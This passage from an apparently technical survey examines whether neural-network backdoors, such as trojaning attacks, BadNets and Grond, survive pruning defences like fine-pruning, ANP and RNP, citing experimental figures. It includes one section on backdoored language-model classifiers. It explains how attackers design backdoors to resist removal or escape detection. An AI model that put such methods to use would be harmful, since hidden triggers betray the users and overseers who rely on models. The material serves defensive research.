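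The researchers also claim that an attacker who expects only fine-tuning should use the ordinary backdoor. That holds for traffic signs, where the ordinary version kept 92.1% success and the pruning-aware version 41.9%. On speech, the pruning-aware version did better, with 52.0% success against 43.5%.

The attacker in these tests prepares for pruning but not for the retraining that follows it. Kang Liu and colleagues cannot rule out that an attacker could find weights from which retraining on clean data would settle on a nearby solution that still contains the backdoor. They suggest adding random noise to the weights before retraining as a stronger but slower defence.

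### The speech backdoor was not a trojaning attack

Kang Liu and colleagues used pruning to cut the success of a speech backdoor from 77% to 13%. They had planted the backdoor with the BadNets recipe, adding 300 recordings with a noise pattern and false labels to the training set and retraining the network. They do not report choosing any neurons, computing the trigger from them, reconstructing training data or restricting retraining to the later layers. A reader could easily mistake the result for a test of a trojaning attack, because they attribute the backdoor to Yingqi Liu and colleagues and use that group's recordings.

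The two backdoors also behave differently. The trojaning attack sends every triggered input to one target label, and it succeeded 100% of the time on spoken digits. Kang Liu and colleagues' version makes the network classify each digit as the next one, and it succeeded 77% of the time. Their paper therefore does not test pruning against the trojaning attack, although it gives good evidence that an attacker who prepares for pruning can protect an ordinary backdoor from it.

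### Adding preparation to the trojaning recipe

Wang, Nepal and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks against Transfer Learning with Pre-trained Deep Learning Models*, combine the two ideas. They study transfer learning, in which a user takes a published "teacher" network, keeps its early layers and retrains the rest for a new task. Their attacker follows the trojaning recipe, again without the original training data, but makes two additions. First, the attacker ranks neurons, for example by their average activation on public data, and chooses ones that activate fairly weakly but are still useful. These neurons are meant to be too useful for a defender to prune and too weakly activated for fine-tuning to change much. Second, the attacker adds decoys like those of Kang Liu and colleagues.

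On a face network, the full attack lost its effect only after the defender had pruned more than 86% of the neurons and clean accuracy had fallen below 20%. On a network that classifies heartbeats, pruning enough to reduce attack success from 93.3% to 40% also reduced clean accuracy to below 40%.

The researchers also pruned a version with neither addition. Its attack success fell to 10% with a 5% loss of clean accuracy, much as in Kang Liu and colleagues' tests of ordinary backdoors. This suggests that building a trigger around internal neurons is not enough to resist pruning. The evidence is not decisive, because Wang and colleagues do not explain how they chose the neurons for this version, and a badly chosen neuron may not respond to its trigger at all.

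The evidence for the decoys is stronger than the evidence for the ranking. When the researchers kept the ranking but dropped the decoy-style retraining, the attack succeeded 31.5% of the time on the original face data after pruning and fine-tuning, while the full attack succeeded 95.4% of the time. On the heartbeat data, the rates were 38.2% and 93.3%. Choosing neurons by rank therefore gave only limited protection by itself.

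The researchers compared the ranked choice of neuron with a random one. The attack succeeded 95.4% of the time on faces with the ranked neuron and 48.2% with the random one. However, the trigger raised the ranked neuron's activation from 0 to about 100 and did not change the random neuron's activation. The comparison therefore confirms Yingqi Liu and colleagues' finding that an attacker needs a neuron that responds to the trigger, but it doesn't show that choosing by rank helps the attack survive pruning.

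The figures also call for some caution. The full attack has identical results in three separate comparisons, although the paper names different defences for them, so it is hard to tell which defences were active when the researchers measured the 95.4%.

### Triggers that survive pruning without decoys

Some attackers make pruning harder through the trigger alone. In *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers*, Li, Li and colleagues (2020) use a separate network to hide a short text in each picture as faint noise. The noise differs from picture to picture, so there is no fixed patch. Their attacker poisons 10% of the training data and controls nothing else about the training.

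They suggest that ordinary backdoors use separate neurons because a few independent neurons are enough to detect a simple, fixed patch. A trigger that changes with every picture is more complicated and may need neurons that also process clean inputs. In their main tests, on object and face recognition with ResNet-18, attack success stayed above 95% after pruning 20% of the last convolutional layer, whereas the success of BadNets fell sharply. In one further test, on object recognition with VGG-16, attack success was over 95% with 60% of the neurons pruned.

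The share of pruned neurons is a poor measure of resistance by itself. Kang Liu and colleagues had to prune at least 68% of a layer's neurons before their ordinary backdoors failed, while BadNets in a ResNet-18 weakened at 20% pruning. A defender needs to know how often the attack still succeeds once pruning has lowered clean accuracy as far as the defender will accept.

Another of Li and colleagues' experiments raises doubts about their explanation. They added to each picture the noise computed for a different picture. The attack then succeeded only 23.3% of the time on objects, as expected if each trigger is specific to its picture, but still succeeded 98.1% of the time on faces. The face network had evidently learned something that all the triggers share, yet its backdoor also survived when 20% of the neurons were pruned. Faintness alone does not explain the result either, because a competing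 attack that blends a faint white square into the corner of each picture fell below 10% success on both tasks.

In *Semantic Host-free Trojan Attack*, Harikumar, Do and colleagues (2021) use whole pictures as triggers. A traffic-sign network might, for example, learn to label any photograph of a cat as a stop sign. They trained such networks with 50 pictures of the trigger object, and the attack worked with all 50 and with 81.5% of new pictures of the same kind of object. Pruning did not reduce success with the training pictures. Success with new pictures fell slightly, and only after they had removed most of the layer they were pruning.

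In a second version, the trigger resembles the normal data. The researchers used cars as the trigger and trained an image network on data whose only cars were 25 pictures labelled "truck". The network labelled 82.6% of new car pictures "truck", and this share rose as pruning continued. This is weak evidence of a pruning-resistant backdoor, because the network has no label for cars and "truck" is the closest one, so a clean network would probably give many of the pictures the same label.

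Testing the triggers on a clean network can settle that kind of doubt. *Temporal Poisoning*, the study of spiking networks, reports such a test, using triggers that change only the timing of the input. With these triggers, a clean digit-recognition network gave the target label at most 1.18% of the time, so nearly all of the attack's success on the poisoned version came from the poisoning.

### Spreading the backdoor over many neurons

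Decoys protect a backdoor from a defender who ranks neurons by their activity on clean inputs. An attacker who spreads the backdoor across many neurons could make it hard to prune under other rankings too, because no small group of neurons would be responsible for it. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* points out that removal methods often depend on the backdoor being concentrated in a few neurons.

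Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, looked for such concentration in 12 existing attacks. They measured how much the trigger changes each neuron's output:

$$\text{TAC}_k = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\big\lVert f_k(x)-f_k(x')\big\rVert_2$$

Here $D$ is a set of clean pictures, $x'$ is the picture $x$ with the trigger added, and $f_k$ is the output of neuron $k$. The measurement requires the real trigger, so it is useful for analysis but is not a practical defence. In the backdoored networks, some neurons stood out clearly. The researchers then pruned those neurons for ten of the attacks, and in every case found a cut-off that removed the backdoor while keeping clean accuracy high. Those backdoors therefore relied on neurons largely separate from the ones needed for clean accuracy, even though many of the attackers had worked hard to hide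 their triggers.

The Grond attack prevents individual neurons from standing out. Its trigger is a faint pattern over the whole picture, computed on a separate clean network so that it already pushes pictures towards the target label. The attacker controls the training and, after each round, finds the neurons whose weights make them unusually sensitive and resets those weights to the layer's average. The backdoor can survive this repeated weakening only by relying on many neurons.

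The researchers tested all 13 attacks against fine-pruning and three newer pruning methods, using ResNet-18 and a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. The table shows selected attack success results.

| Attack | How it works | No defence | After fine-pruning | Average after four pruning methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Fixed patch | 100% | 71.7% | 33.9% |
| Blend | Faint picture over the whole image | 100% | 99.99% | 39.7% |
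| WaNet | Slight warping of the image | 99.4% | 4.6% | 2.6% |
| Narcissus | Pattern with features of the target class | 99.6% | 96.5% | 84.5% |
| DFBA | A path of one neuron per layer | 100% | 0.03% | 5.0% |
| Grond, 1% of data poisoned | Spread over many neurons | 93.5% | 96.3% | 92.6% |

DFBA is the closest of these to a neuron-targeted trojan. The attacker edits a trained network directly, without data or retraining, so that the trigger's signal passes through a single neuron in every layer except the output. Fine-pruning removed the backdoor almost completely. Choosing the neurons did not protect it, and using so few probably made it easier to remove.

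BadNets and Blend still had high success rates after fine-pruning, even though the attacker had not prepared for it. But in Kang Liu and colleagues' own results, fine-pruning cut the success rates of two of three ordinary backdoors to 2% or less. Whether a backdoor survives fine-pruning may therefore depend more on the network, the data or the defender's settings than on whether the attacker anticipated pruning.

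The evidence that the backdoor shares neurons with the normal task is better for Grond. When Xu and colleagues pruned the neurons most sensitive to its real trigger, clean accuracy fell. Even a defender who knew the exact trigger, and could therefore rank the neurons far better than any real defender, would have had to damage the network to prune out the backdoor.

The researchers also added Grond's resetting step to other attacks, which made them more successful against one of the newer pruning methods, especially attacks such as BadNets and Blend. Preparing for pruning can therefore help attacks with ordinary triggers, as Kang Liu and colleagues' account implies. But it helped much less with attacks such as WaNet, which change the picture only subtly. Xu and colleagues suspect that such a weak signal needs a few strongly responding neurons to have any effect, which limits how widely the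 attacker can spread that effect across neurons.

Grond did not always need its resetting step to resist pruning. In InceptionNeXt, a larger network, attack success after one of the newer pruning methods was 96.6% without the step and 96.9% with it. Grond's trigger was evidently enough by itself, perhaps because it uses features that the network already relies on to recognise the target class. The step made a large difference against a method based on fine-tuning, raising attack success from 2.4% to 92.0%.

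### Backdoors that are hard to see in the weights

Not every recent attacker takes precautions against pruning. *Lazare, veni foras* acknowledges that fine-pruning could remove the neurons its attack relies on, because they matter little to ordinary predictions.

In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) aim to hide a backdoor from anyone who inspects the weights. Their attacker starts with a trained image network and slightly changes the weights of a few neurons in each fully connected layer, along a secret direction that involves only some of each neuron's inputs. The attacker then adds random noise to cover the changes. Choudhary and colleagues prove that telling the result apart from a clean network with similar noise is at least as hard as sparse PCA detection, the problem of spotting a hidden direction of this kind in noisy data. Under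 standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm can solve that problem in the relevant range.

On small photographs, the attack succeeded 93.5% to 99.6% of the time, depending on the network, and lowered clean accuracy by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points. Three detection methods, including *Neural Cleanse*, did little better than guessing. Fine-tuning reduced attack success much more in some networks than in others.

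The proof concerns detection, but a defender can prune or retrain a network without first establishing that it has a backdoor. Choudhary and colleagues recommend more work on such defences. Whether pruning works depends on whether the network needs the altered neurons for clean inputs, and a backdoor can be undetectable from the weights in either case.

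## The view that pruning fails because defenders rank neurons badly

Pruning the least active neurons first spares any backdoor neuron that clean inputs also activate. On the third view, the ranking is at fault. Backdoor neurons may differ from their neighbours in something other than average activation, and a defender who measures that difference could remove them before clean accuracy suffers. The failed pruning of the trojaned face recogniser also fits this view, because a ranking based on a reverse-engineered trigger missed most of the neurons that responded to the real one. Since 2019, researchers have proposed several scores for ranking neurons that give far better results than fine-pruning, but the tests did not include a network trojaned with the 2018 method.

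### The largest activation

Kaidi Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Defending against Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks*, studied the last convolutional layer of a traffic-sign network with a BadNets backdoor. Each of the layer's 128 channels outputs a grid of activations $a_1, \dots, a_n$, one for each position in the picture. The researchers compared three ways of turning a grid into a single score:

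$$\lVert a\rVert_1=\sum_i |a_i| \qquad \lVert a\rVert_2=\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2} \qquad \lVert a\rVert_\infty=\max_i |a_i|$$

The trigger changed the third score, the largest activation, more than it changed the others, because a small patch affects only a few positions. If one of 36 activations rises from 1 to 10 while the others stay at 1, the sum rises by a quarter but the maximum rises tenfold.

The defender therefore removes channels whose largest activation exceeds a threshold. The defender starts the threshold at the highest value that clean pictures produce, 32.3 in this network, and lowers it as long as clean accuracy holds. The method needs a set of test pictures, and the researchers also used reverse-engineered triggers to study the channels. At a threshold of 7, attack success fell from 81.61% to 48.42% and clean accuracy from 96.91% to 95.21%. Lowering the threshold to 6 left attack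 success at 42.99% and reduced clean accuracy to 91.38%. Both thresholds are far below 32.3, which suggests that a channel's largest activation did not reliably separate backdoor channels from useful ones.

The rule did worse in later tests. *Pre-activation Distributions Expose Backdoor Neurons* (Zheng, Tang and colleagues, 2022) applied it to seven backdoors in ResNet-18, a common image network. It cut one backdoor's success rate from 93.89% to 6.67% but left the other six above 88%. Kaidi Xu and colleagues cited the trojaning attack but tested only the traffic-sign backdoor.

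### Disturbing neurons to find the sensitive ones

Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, rank neurons by how much damage a small change to them can do. Their method, ANP, multiplies a neuron's weights and bias by numbers close to 1, so that its activation becomes

$$h = \phi\big((1+\delta)\,w^\top a + (1+\xi)\,b\big)$$

Here $a$ holds the activations from the previous layer, and $\delta$ and $\xi$ may lie anywhere between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$. The defender looks for the changes that most increase the network's loss $L$ on clean inputs:

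$$\max_{\delta,\,\xi\,\in\,[-\epsilon,\epsilon]^n} L\big((1+\delta)\odot w,\;(1+\xi)\odot b\big)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means that each of the $n$ neurons has its own multiplier. Wu and Wang found that backdoored networks made more errors than a clean one under changes of the same size. Most of the errors were the target label, even though no picture carried a trigger. The extra training examples that BadNets gives the target class don't seem to explain this result, because a clean network trained with an equally oversized class was about as stable as an ordinary clean one.

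Such a score can identify a neuron for pruning that a ranking by average activation would keep. For example, suppose that a network's choice between "stop sign" and "speed limit" depends on three neurons, and that all the defender's clean pictures are stop signs, which produce the values below. The last column allows for changes of up to 10% in the direction that most favours the wrong label.

| Neuron | Weighted sum | Bias | Activation | Label it supports | Activation after the worst change |
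|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1 | 0 | 1 | Stop sign | 0.9 |
| F | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 | Stop sign | 2.25 |
| G | 12 | −9 | 3 | Speed limit | 5.1 |

On a clean stop sign, "stop sign" wins by 3.5 to 3. The trigger raises G's weighted sum to 15 and its activation to 6, so "speed limit" wins. G has the highest average activation of the three neurons, so it looks the safest. A defender who prunes the least active neuron first removes E, which lowers the score for "stop sign" to 2.5. The network then misclassifies clean stop signs, so the defender stops before pruning G.

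Sensitivity gives the opposite ranking. The worst change to E or F shifts a score by 0.1 or 0.25 and leaves the output correct. The worst change to G raises its activation by 2.1, to 12 × 1.1 − 9 × 0.9 = 5.1, and the network outputs "speed limit" without any trigger. G is sensitive because its activation is a small difference between two large numbers.

A defender who finds G may still be unable to remove it safely. Pruning G is harmless if another neuron also recognises speed-limit signs. If G is the only one that does, even a defender with a perfect ranking must either keep the backdoor or damage the network's performance on its normal task.

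In a real network, ANP disturbs all the neurons at once and learns a pruning mask, which gives each neuron a value $m$ between 0 and 1:

$$\min_{m\in[0,1]^n}\Big[\alpha\,L(m\odot w,\,b)+(1-\alpha)\max_{\delta,\,\xi\,\in\,[-\epsilon,\epsilon]^n}L\big((m+\delta)\odot w,\,(1+\xi)\odot b\big)\Big]$$

The first term favours accuracy on clean inputs, the second favours stability when the neurons change, and $\alpha$ balances the two. The procedure has four steps:

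1. Set every mask value to 1.
2. Take a batch of clean pictures and find the changes that increase the loss most.
3. Adjust the mask to lower the combined loss, and repeat steps 2 and 3 with new batches.
4. Prune every neuron whose mask value has fallen below a threshold, and leave the others as they were.

ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights but only 4,810 neurons, so the mask is small enough to learn from little data. Wu and Wang used 500 labelled pictures, or 1% of the training set. They tested six backdoors in networks that sort small photographs into ten classes.

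| Attack | Success before | Success after fine-pruning | Success after ANP | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after ANP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 99.97% | 5.34% | 0.45% | 93.73% | 90.20% |
| Noise blended over the picture | 100% | 65.39% | 0.46% | 94.82% | 93.44% |
| Different trigger for each picture, one target label | 98.49% | 20.73% | 0.88% | 93.89% | 92.62% |
| Different trigger for each picture, next label as target | 92.88% | 32.36% | 0.86% | 94.10% | 92.79% |
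| Patches on correctly labelled pictures | 99.94% | 3.40% | 3.98% | 93.78% | 92.67% |
| Wave pattern over the picture | 94.26% | 0.32% | 0.28% | 93.64% | 93.40% |

With only 50 clean pictures, average attack success stayed below 6%, but clean accuracy fell to between 85.7% and 89.5%.

ANP and fine-pruning differ in more than how they score neurons, because ANP can prune any layer and fine-pruning prunes only the last convolutional one. Learning the same mask without disturbing the neurons is a better test of the score. When this was done, no mask value came close to zero. Removing more than 5% of the neurons in the order given by this mask still stopped the BadNets backdoor, but it hurt clean accuracy much more than ANP did. The disturbances therefore improved the ranking.

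Wu and Wang did not test ANP against the trojaning attack, and it may not work as well there. The trojaned face recogniser has its chosen neuron and all its retrained weights in fully connected layers, and pruning was less effective in the fully connected layer of a small digit network that Wu and Wang tested. Removing two neurons from a convolutional layer of that network cut attack success to 0.43% and left clean accuracy at 99.04%. Removing 150 of the 512 neurons in the fully connected layer left attack success at 4.42% and clean accuracy at 92.48%.

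### Looking for two populations in one neuron

Zheng and colleagues look at a neuron's pre-activation, which is its total before the nonlinear function. For a channel, they take the largest total in the grid. Across many inputs, an ordinary neuron's totals roughly form a bell curve. In a typical backdoor neuron, clean and triggered inputs form two separate curves. They propose one score for a defender who has the poisoned training data and another for a defender who has only the network and some clean pictures.

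The first score is differential entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is:

$$h(Z) = -\int p(z)\,\log p(z)\,dz$$

Here $p(z)$ is the density of the neuron's totals. Among all distributions with the same variance, the bell curve has the highest entropy. The defender rescales each neuron's totals to a variance of 1, computes their entropy, and prunes the neurons whose entropy is far below their layer's average.

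Suppose a neuron's totals have a mean of 0 on clean inputs and 10 on triggered ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, and that 10% of the training inputs carry the trigger. The entropy of the rescaled mixture is about 0.59, compared with 1.42 for a single bell curve, so the neuron stands out.

The second score uses batch normalisation, a step in many networks that rescales each neuron's values with a mean and variance recorded during training. If the training data contained triggers, the recorded figures describe the mixture of clean and triggered inputs. The defender measures the mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ on clean pictures and compares them with the stored $\tilde\mu$ and $\tilde\sigma^2$:

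$$D = \log\frac{\tilde\sigma}{\sigma}+\frac{\sigma^2+(\mu-\tilde\mu)^2}{2\tilde\sigma^2}-\frac12$$

If the two pairs match, $D$ is 0. The neuron in the example has a stored mean of 1 and a stored variance of 10, which gives $D = 1.15 + 0.10 - 0.50 = 0.75$. The defender prunes neurons whose $D$ is unusually high for their layer.

Zheng and colleagues tested two pruning methods on small photographs, against seven backdoors that succeeded between 93.89% and 100% of the time before pruning. Entropy pruning reduced the success rates to between 0.61% and 8.90%, and batch-statistic pruning reduced them to between 0.64% and 7.03%. Clean accuracy never fell by as much as one percentage point. For the standard BadNets attack, which began with 100% success and 93.86% clean accuracy, entropy pruning left 0.86% success and 93.88% accuracy, and batch-statistic pruning left 1.60% and 93.60%.

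The hardest backdoor to remove used a reflection, like one in a window, as its trigger. On a larger dataset, its success rate fell from 80.61% only to 17.07% when neurons were pruned by entropy, and to 23.79% when they were pruned by batch statistics. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the neurons' totals for clean and triggered inputs lie closer together in this attack.

They mention Yingqi Liu's attack but excluded it, along with other attacks that don't poison the training data, because these assume a very powerful attacker. Neither score may transfer to Liu's attack. Entropy pruning needs the poisoned examples, and the attacker has no reason to share the reconstructed ones. Batch-statistic pruning needs stored statistics that the poisoned examples have altered. The attacker does not retrain the layers up to the chosen neuron, so any statistics stored there may still be those of the original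 network. The retrained layers might show a mismatch, but reconstructed pictures look so unlike real ones that neurons not involved in the trojan might show it too.

### Unlearning and recovering

Yige Li, Lyu and colleagues (2023), in *Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, first damage the network's normal behaviour and then watch which parts get in the way of repairing it. Their method, RNP, uses the same small set of clean, labelled pictures throughout:

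1. Train the network in reverse, changing all the weights $\theta$ to increase the loss, until clean accuracy falls to the level of guessing:

$$\max_{\theta}\; L\big(f(x;\theta),\,y\big)$$

2. Keep the damaged weights $\hat\theta$ fixed and give each filter, the set of weights behind one channel, a multiplier $m$ between 0 and 1. Starting from 1, adjust only the multipliers to bring accuracy back:

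$$\min_{m\in[0,1]^n}\; L\big(f(x;\,m\odot\hat\theta),\,y\big)$$

3. Return to the original network and prune the filters with the lowest multipliers.

The first step uses only clean pictures, so it mainly damages what the network needs to classify them. The backdoor mostly survives, and the damaged network tends to give every picture the target label. Turning down the filters that push towards this label can then recover correct answers. Li and colleagues describe this somewhat differently, saying that the network reuses backdoor neurons to make up for lost clean features.

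Both steps were necessary. On a BadNets network, pruning right after the first step removed the backdoor but left clean accuracy at 40.5%. The second step alone left attack success at 100%.

The next table shows results for ResNet-18 with 500 clean pictures. Each cell gives attack success followed by clean accuracy.

| Attack | No defence | Fine-pruning | ANP | RNP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% / 93.4% | 15.1% / 88.2% | 0.5% / 91.6% | 0.2% / 92.2% |
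| "Trojan" | 99.9% / 93.2% | 56.5% / 85.4% | 1.0% / 92.4% | 2.2% / 92.6% |
| Feature collision | 100% / 94.7% | 98.5% / 87.6% | 74.8% / 82.0% | 1.8% / 90.9% |
| Average of 12 attacks | 96.3% / 93.5% | 56.5% / 85.8% | 14.3% / 90.6% | 5.0% / 92.2% |

The feature-collision attack makes the network represent poisoned and clean pictures in similar ways. Li and colleagues suspect this is why ANP, which looks for unusually sensitive neurons, could not find the ones to prune.

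The "Trojan" row tests a backdoor learned from poisoned data with a borrowed trigger, so it does not supply the missing test of the trojaning attack. The researchers cite Yingqi Liu's paper for the row, but they put a trigger described as a "reversed watermark" on 10% of the training pictures and trained the network on the poisoned data for 200 rounds. They do not report choosing a neuron in that network, computing the trigger from it or retraining only the later layers.

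It still shows that a trigger pattern in the style of the trojaning attack is not enough to make a backdoor hard to prune. Both methods also cut this backdoor's success to below 8% on traffic signs and on larger photographs. If real neuron-targeted trojans resist these methods, the reason must be how the attacker builds them into the network.

### Backdoors without a few separate neurons

All these scores assume that a fairly small group of neurons carries the backdoor and that the network can do without them. Zheng and colleagues state this explicitly. They call a neuron a backdoor neuron if removing it weakens the backdoor by more than a set amount, and they assume that at least one exists. They say their methods work only if clean and triggered inputs differ strongly in those neurons alone.

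The assumption seems reasonable for many published attacks. RNP removed between 28 and 155 neurons to treat the 12 backdoors, at most about 3% of the network. Attacks with complex triggers tended to need more pruning than attacks with a simple patch.

Poisoning fewer pictures makes the backdoor neurons harder to separate from the rest. When Li and colleagues poisoned 500 pictures in a BadNets attack instead of 5,000, ANP left attack success at 75.8% and cut clean accuracy to 59.4%, while RNP left attack success at 5.3% and clean accuracy at 84.8%. With 250 poisoned pictures, both methods removed the backdoor, but clean accuracy fell to 14.4% with ANP and 56.3% with RNP. This weakness may not help a trojaning attacker, who stamps the trigger on a copy of every reconstructed image, so half of the retraining examples carry it.

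An attacker can also prepare for the new scores. In one of Li and colleagues' tests, the attacker used RNP to find the backdoor neurons, disturbed them and retrained the network on clean data. This weakened the backdoor, which then worked only 73.4% of the time before any defence. ANP reduced that rate to 54.0%, and RNP reduced it to 18.1%.

Grond, the attack that repeatedly weakens prominent neurons during training, is a harder case. Xiaoyun Xu, Koffas and their co-authors tested three newer pruning methods against it: ANP, RNP and channel Lipschitzness pruning. Channel Lipschitzness pruning needs no data, because it uses the weights to estimate how strongly each channel can amplify a change in its input, and removes the channels with the highest values. One can use the published averages to work out how these three methods did without fine-pruning.

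| Attack | Success after fine-pruning | Average success after the three newer methods |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 71.7% | about 21% |
| Blend | 99.99% | about 20% |
| Narcissus | 96.5% | about 81% |
| Grond | 96.3% | about 91% |

Better neuron scores helped a lot against BadNets and Blend, as the third view predicts. They helped much less against Narcissus, whose trigger contains features of the target class, and hardly at all against Grond. This supports Kang Liu and colleagues' position that an attacker can adapt to pruning, although Grond's designers adapted to a different kind of score.

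Newer pruning rules have had only partial success on language models. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* compares several of them on a model that classifies sentences by sentiment. The best rule left 31.71% of triggered sentences with the wrong label under one attack and 28.11% under another. Accuracy on clean sentences was 91.61% and 92.83%, respectively. Some of the wrong labels on triggered sentences could be ordinary mistakes, since the task has only two labels.

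### Choosing where to stop

A defender can use a ranking to decide which neurons to prune first, but not how many to prune. Li and colleagues show how much the number pruned matters by applying RNP to one BadNets network with different thresholds.

| Threshold | Neurons removed | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 100% | 93.39% |
| 0.6 | 11 | 95.5% | 92.84% |
| 0.65 | 23 | 81% | 92.8% |
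| 0.7 | 41 | 0.2% | 92.22% |
| 0.75 | 75 | 0% | 91.17% |
| 0.8 | 178 | 0% | 86.92% |

Between 0.65 and 0.7, the backdoor goes from mostly working to almost never working, while clean accuracy changes by about half a percentage point. A defender without the trigger sees only clean accuracy, shown in the last column. Li and colleagues' rule of pruning until clean accuracy has fallen by about two points would have worked here.

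Published results for the same method can differ widely, and the choice of settings may be one reason. Zheng and colleagues report that a BadNets attack that turns each label into the next still succeeded 86.22% of the time after ANP. Li and colleagues, who also used ResNet-18 and 500 clean pictures, report 6.16% for the same kind of attack after selecting ANP's best result.

In *TARE*, Ruizhi Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) found a related problem in BackdoorBench, a widely used benchmark of attacks and defences. The benchmark's version of ANP chooses the threshold by checking attack success on the test set, which a real defender cannot do. To measure the damage pruning does by itself, the researchers also applied each defence to a nearly identical network trained with at most ten poisoned pictures, too few to create a working backdoor. *SoK* had already recommended such a comparison.

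ANP cleared the BadNets backdoor in all 11 runs, but it lowered the clean accuracy of the network without a backdoor by an average of 2.49 percentage points. Fine-tuning lowered it by only 0.13 points. When Xu and colleagues chose ANP's threshold without looking at attack success, the loss rose to 6.44 points. For WaNet, an attack that slightly warps the picture, the same change raised the loss from 1.78 to 6.79 points.

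There was no backdoor to remove, so removing one cannot explain these losses. ANP must also be pruning neurons that are useful and sensitive but not part of a backdoor. Wu and Wang suspected this in 2021, when they noticed that disturbing a clean network's neurons harms it too.

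## Whether the gap remains when models, triggers and layers are matched

The evidence that neuron-targeted trojans are unusually hard to prune comes mainly from one comparison. In *Neural Cleanse*, pruning 30% of the second-to-last layer nearly eliminated a BadNets backdoor from a traffic-sign network but barely weakened the trojan in a face recogniser. The two networks differed in much more than the attack method. The paper includes partial controls, and later benchmarks run both attacks on identical networks.

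### What else differed in 2019

The two trojaned networks had more labels than the four BadNets networks (2,622, compared with between 10 and 1,283) and larger triggers (7% of the picture, compared with roughly 1%). The traffic-sign network had 8 layers of weights, half as many as the face recogniser.

The PubFig network in BadNets, which recognises 65 people, is a much closer match. The researchers built it from a version of VGG-Face, the face recogniser that Yingqi Liu and colleagues trojaned. The BadNets team had only 5,850 training photographs, too few to train such a large network from scratch, so they froze the first 12 layers and retrained the last four.

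| | PubFig (BadNets) | Trojaned, square trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Starting network | VGG-Face | VGG-Face |
| Labels | 65 | 2,622 |
| Layers retrained | Last four | Last two |
| Training examples | Real photographs, about a tenth with the trigger | Reconstructed faces, half with the trigger |
| Trigger | White square, 24 × 24 pixels | Computed square, about 59 × 59 pixels |
| Clean accuracy lost to the attack | 2.6 points | 6.4 points |
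| Attack success after pruning the second-to-last layer | 0%, with 10% to 30% of neurons removed | 87.3%, with 30% removed |

The gap in the last row is as wide as it was for traffic signs, even though the networks have the same design and the pruned layers are the same size. So neither the face recogniser's architecture nor retraining only the end of a finished network is enough to make a backdoor hard to prune. The differences listed in the other rows remain possible causes.

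The number of labels is a weak explanation for the gap. The YouTube Face network has 1,283 labels, about half as many as the trojaned networks, and its reverse-engineered trigger still appeared in the correct corner at 91% of the real trigger's size. Having that many labels evidently does not lead the search to the wrong part of the picture.

Trigger size does not explain the poor reconstructions either. The researchers enlarged the white square on traffic signs in steps, from 4 × 4 pixels (1.6% of the picture) to 16 × 16 (25%). An 8 × 8 square covers 6.3%, close to the 7% that the trigger covers in the trojaned networks. The reconstructed trigger grew with the real one, whereas in the trojaned networks it was only a small fraction of the real trigger's size. But the paper gives no pruning results for the larger squares, so a large trigger could still make pruning harder in some other way.

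The training examples are harder to rule out as a cause of the gap, because no experiment in this comparison planted a white square using reconstructed faces or a computed trigger using real photographs. The trojaned networks also lost more clean accuracy than any of the BadNets networks, which suggests that retraining disturbed them more.

### The layer that worked best for BadNets

Pruning worked best in the last convolutional layer of the BadNets networks, but *Neural Cleanse* reports no results for that layer in the trojaned networks. The researchers may therefore have pruned the wrong layer of the trojaned networks.

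But in PubFig, the last convolutional layer is the earliest of the four retrained layers, so training could turn some of its channels into detectors for the white square. The trojaning attacker leaves this layer unchanged, so a computed trigger passes through channels that VGG-Face already had, many of which presumably help to recognise faces. Pruning those channels might stop the trigger from reaching the chosen neuron, but it would probably reduce clean accuracy more than in PubFig.

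Pruning failed in the second-to-last layer, which is the first layer that the trojaning attacker retrains. The researchers report no test on the layer just before it, FC6, which contains the chosen neuron. Removing the most strongly excited neurons in FC6 would show directly whether the trojan still depends on the neuron the attacker chose.

### Noisy squares and repeated squares

The filter missed fewer than 0.01% of the randomly coloured squares in the BadNets networks, so a complicated pattern is not enough to explain the filtering gap. But this control doesn't test whether the gap arises because a computed pattern already excites a particular neuron before any retraining, since a network has to be trained to respond to random colours. It also leaves open how well these squares resist pruning, because the paper gives no pruning figures for them. The paper reports that all its repair methods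 worked as expected on triangles and checkerboards, again without figures.

Another test in the paper shows that a defender can reconstruct the wrong trigger even when the attacker has chosen no neurons. The researchers trained a traffic-sign network to give one target label whenever a white square appeared at any of nine positions. The square worked more than 90% of the time at each position. One round of reconstruction and repair dealt with only one of the nine positions, and it took three rounds to bring the success rate below 5% at all of them.

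The trojaned face recognisers may have a similar problem, with several patterns leading to the target label when the attacker intended only one. Either the link to a chosen neuron or the small number of retraining examples could have created the extra patterns.

### Both attacks on the same networks

A benchmark can remove many of these differences by running each attack on the same network and data. *TROJANZOO*, a December 2020 preprint by Pang, Zhang and colleagues, did this for eight attacks, including BadNets and the trojaning attack. It averages the results over ten infected networks per attack and setting, with 100 pairs of clean and triggered inputs for each network. Most of the tests used ResNet-18 and small photographs in ten classes, with a 3 × 3 pixel trigger that covered about 1% of the picture.

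The next table compares the two attacks. Both filters rejected 5% of clean inputs.

| | BadNets | Trojaning attack |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success, no defence | 93.3% | 99.9% |
| Attack success after fine-pruning | 10.4% | 13.4% |
| Attack success after adversarial retraining | 10.1% | 10.3% |
| Attack success after rebuilding the input | 87.3% | 62.5% |
| Triggered inputs caught by the STRIP filter | 7% | 13% |
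| Triggered inputs caught by the NEO filter | 29% | 23% |
| Anomaly index with the *Neural Cleanse* method | 3.08 | 2.69 |
| Pixel overlap of real and reconstructed triggers | 0.55 | 0.70 |

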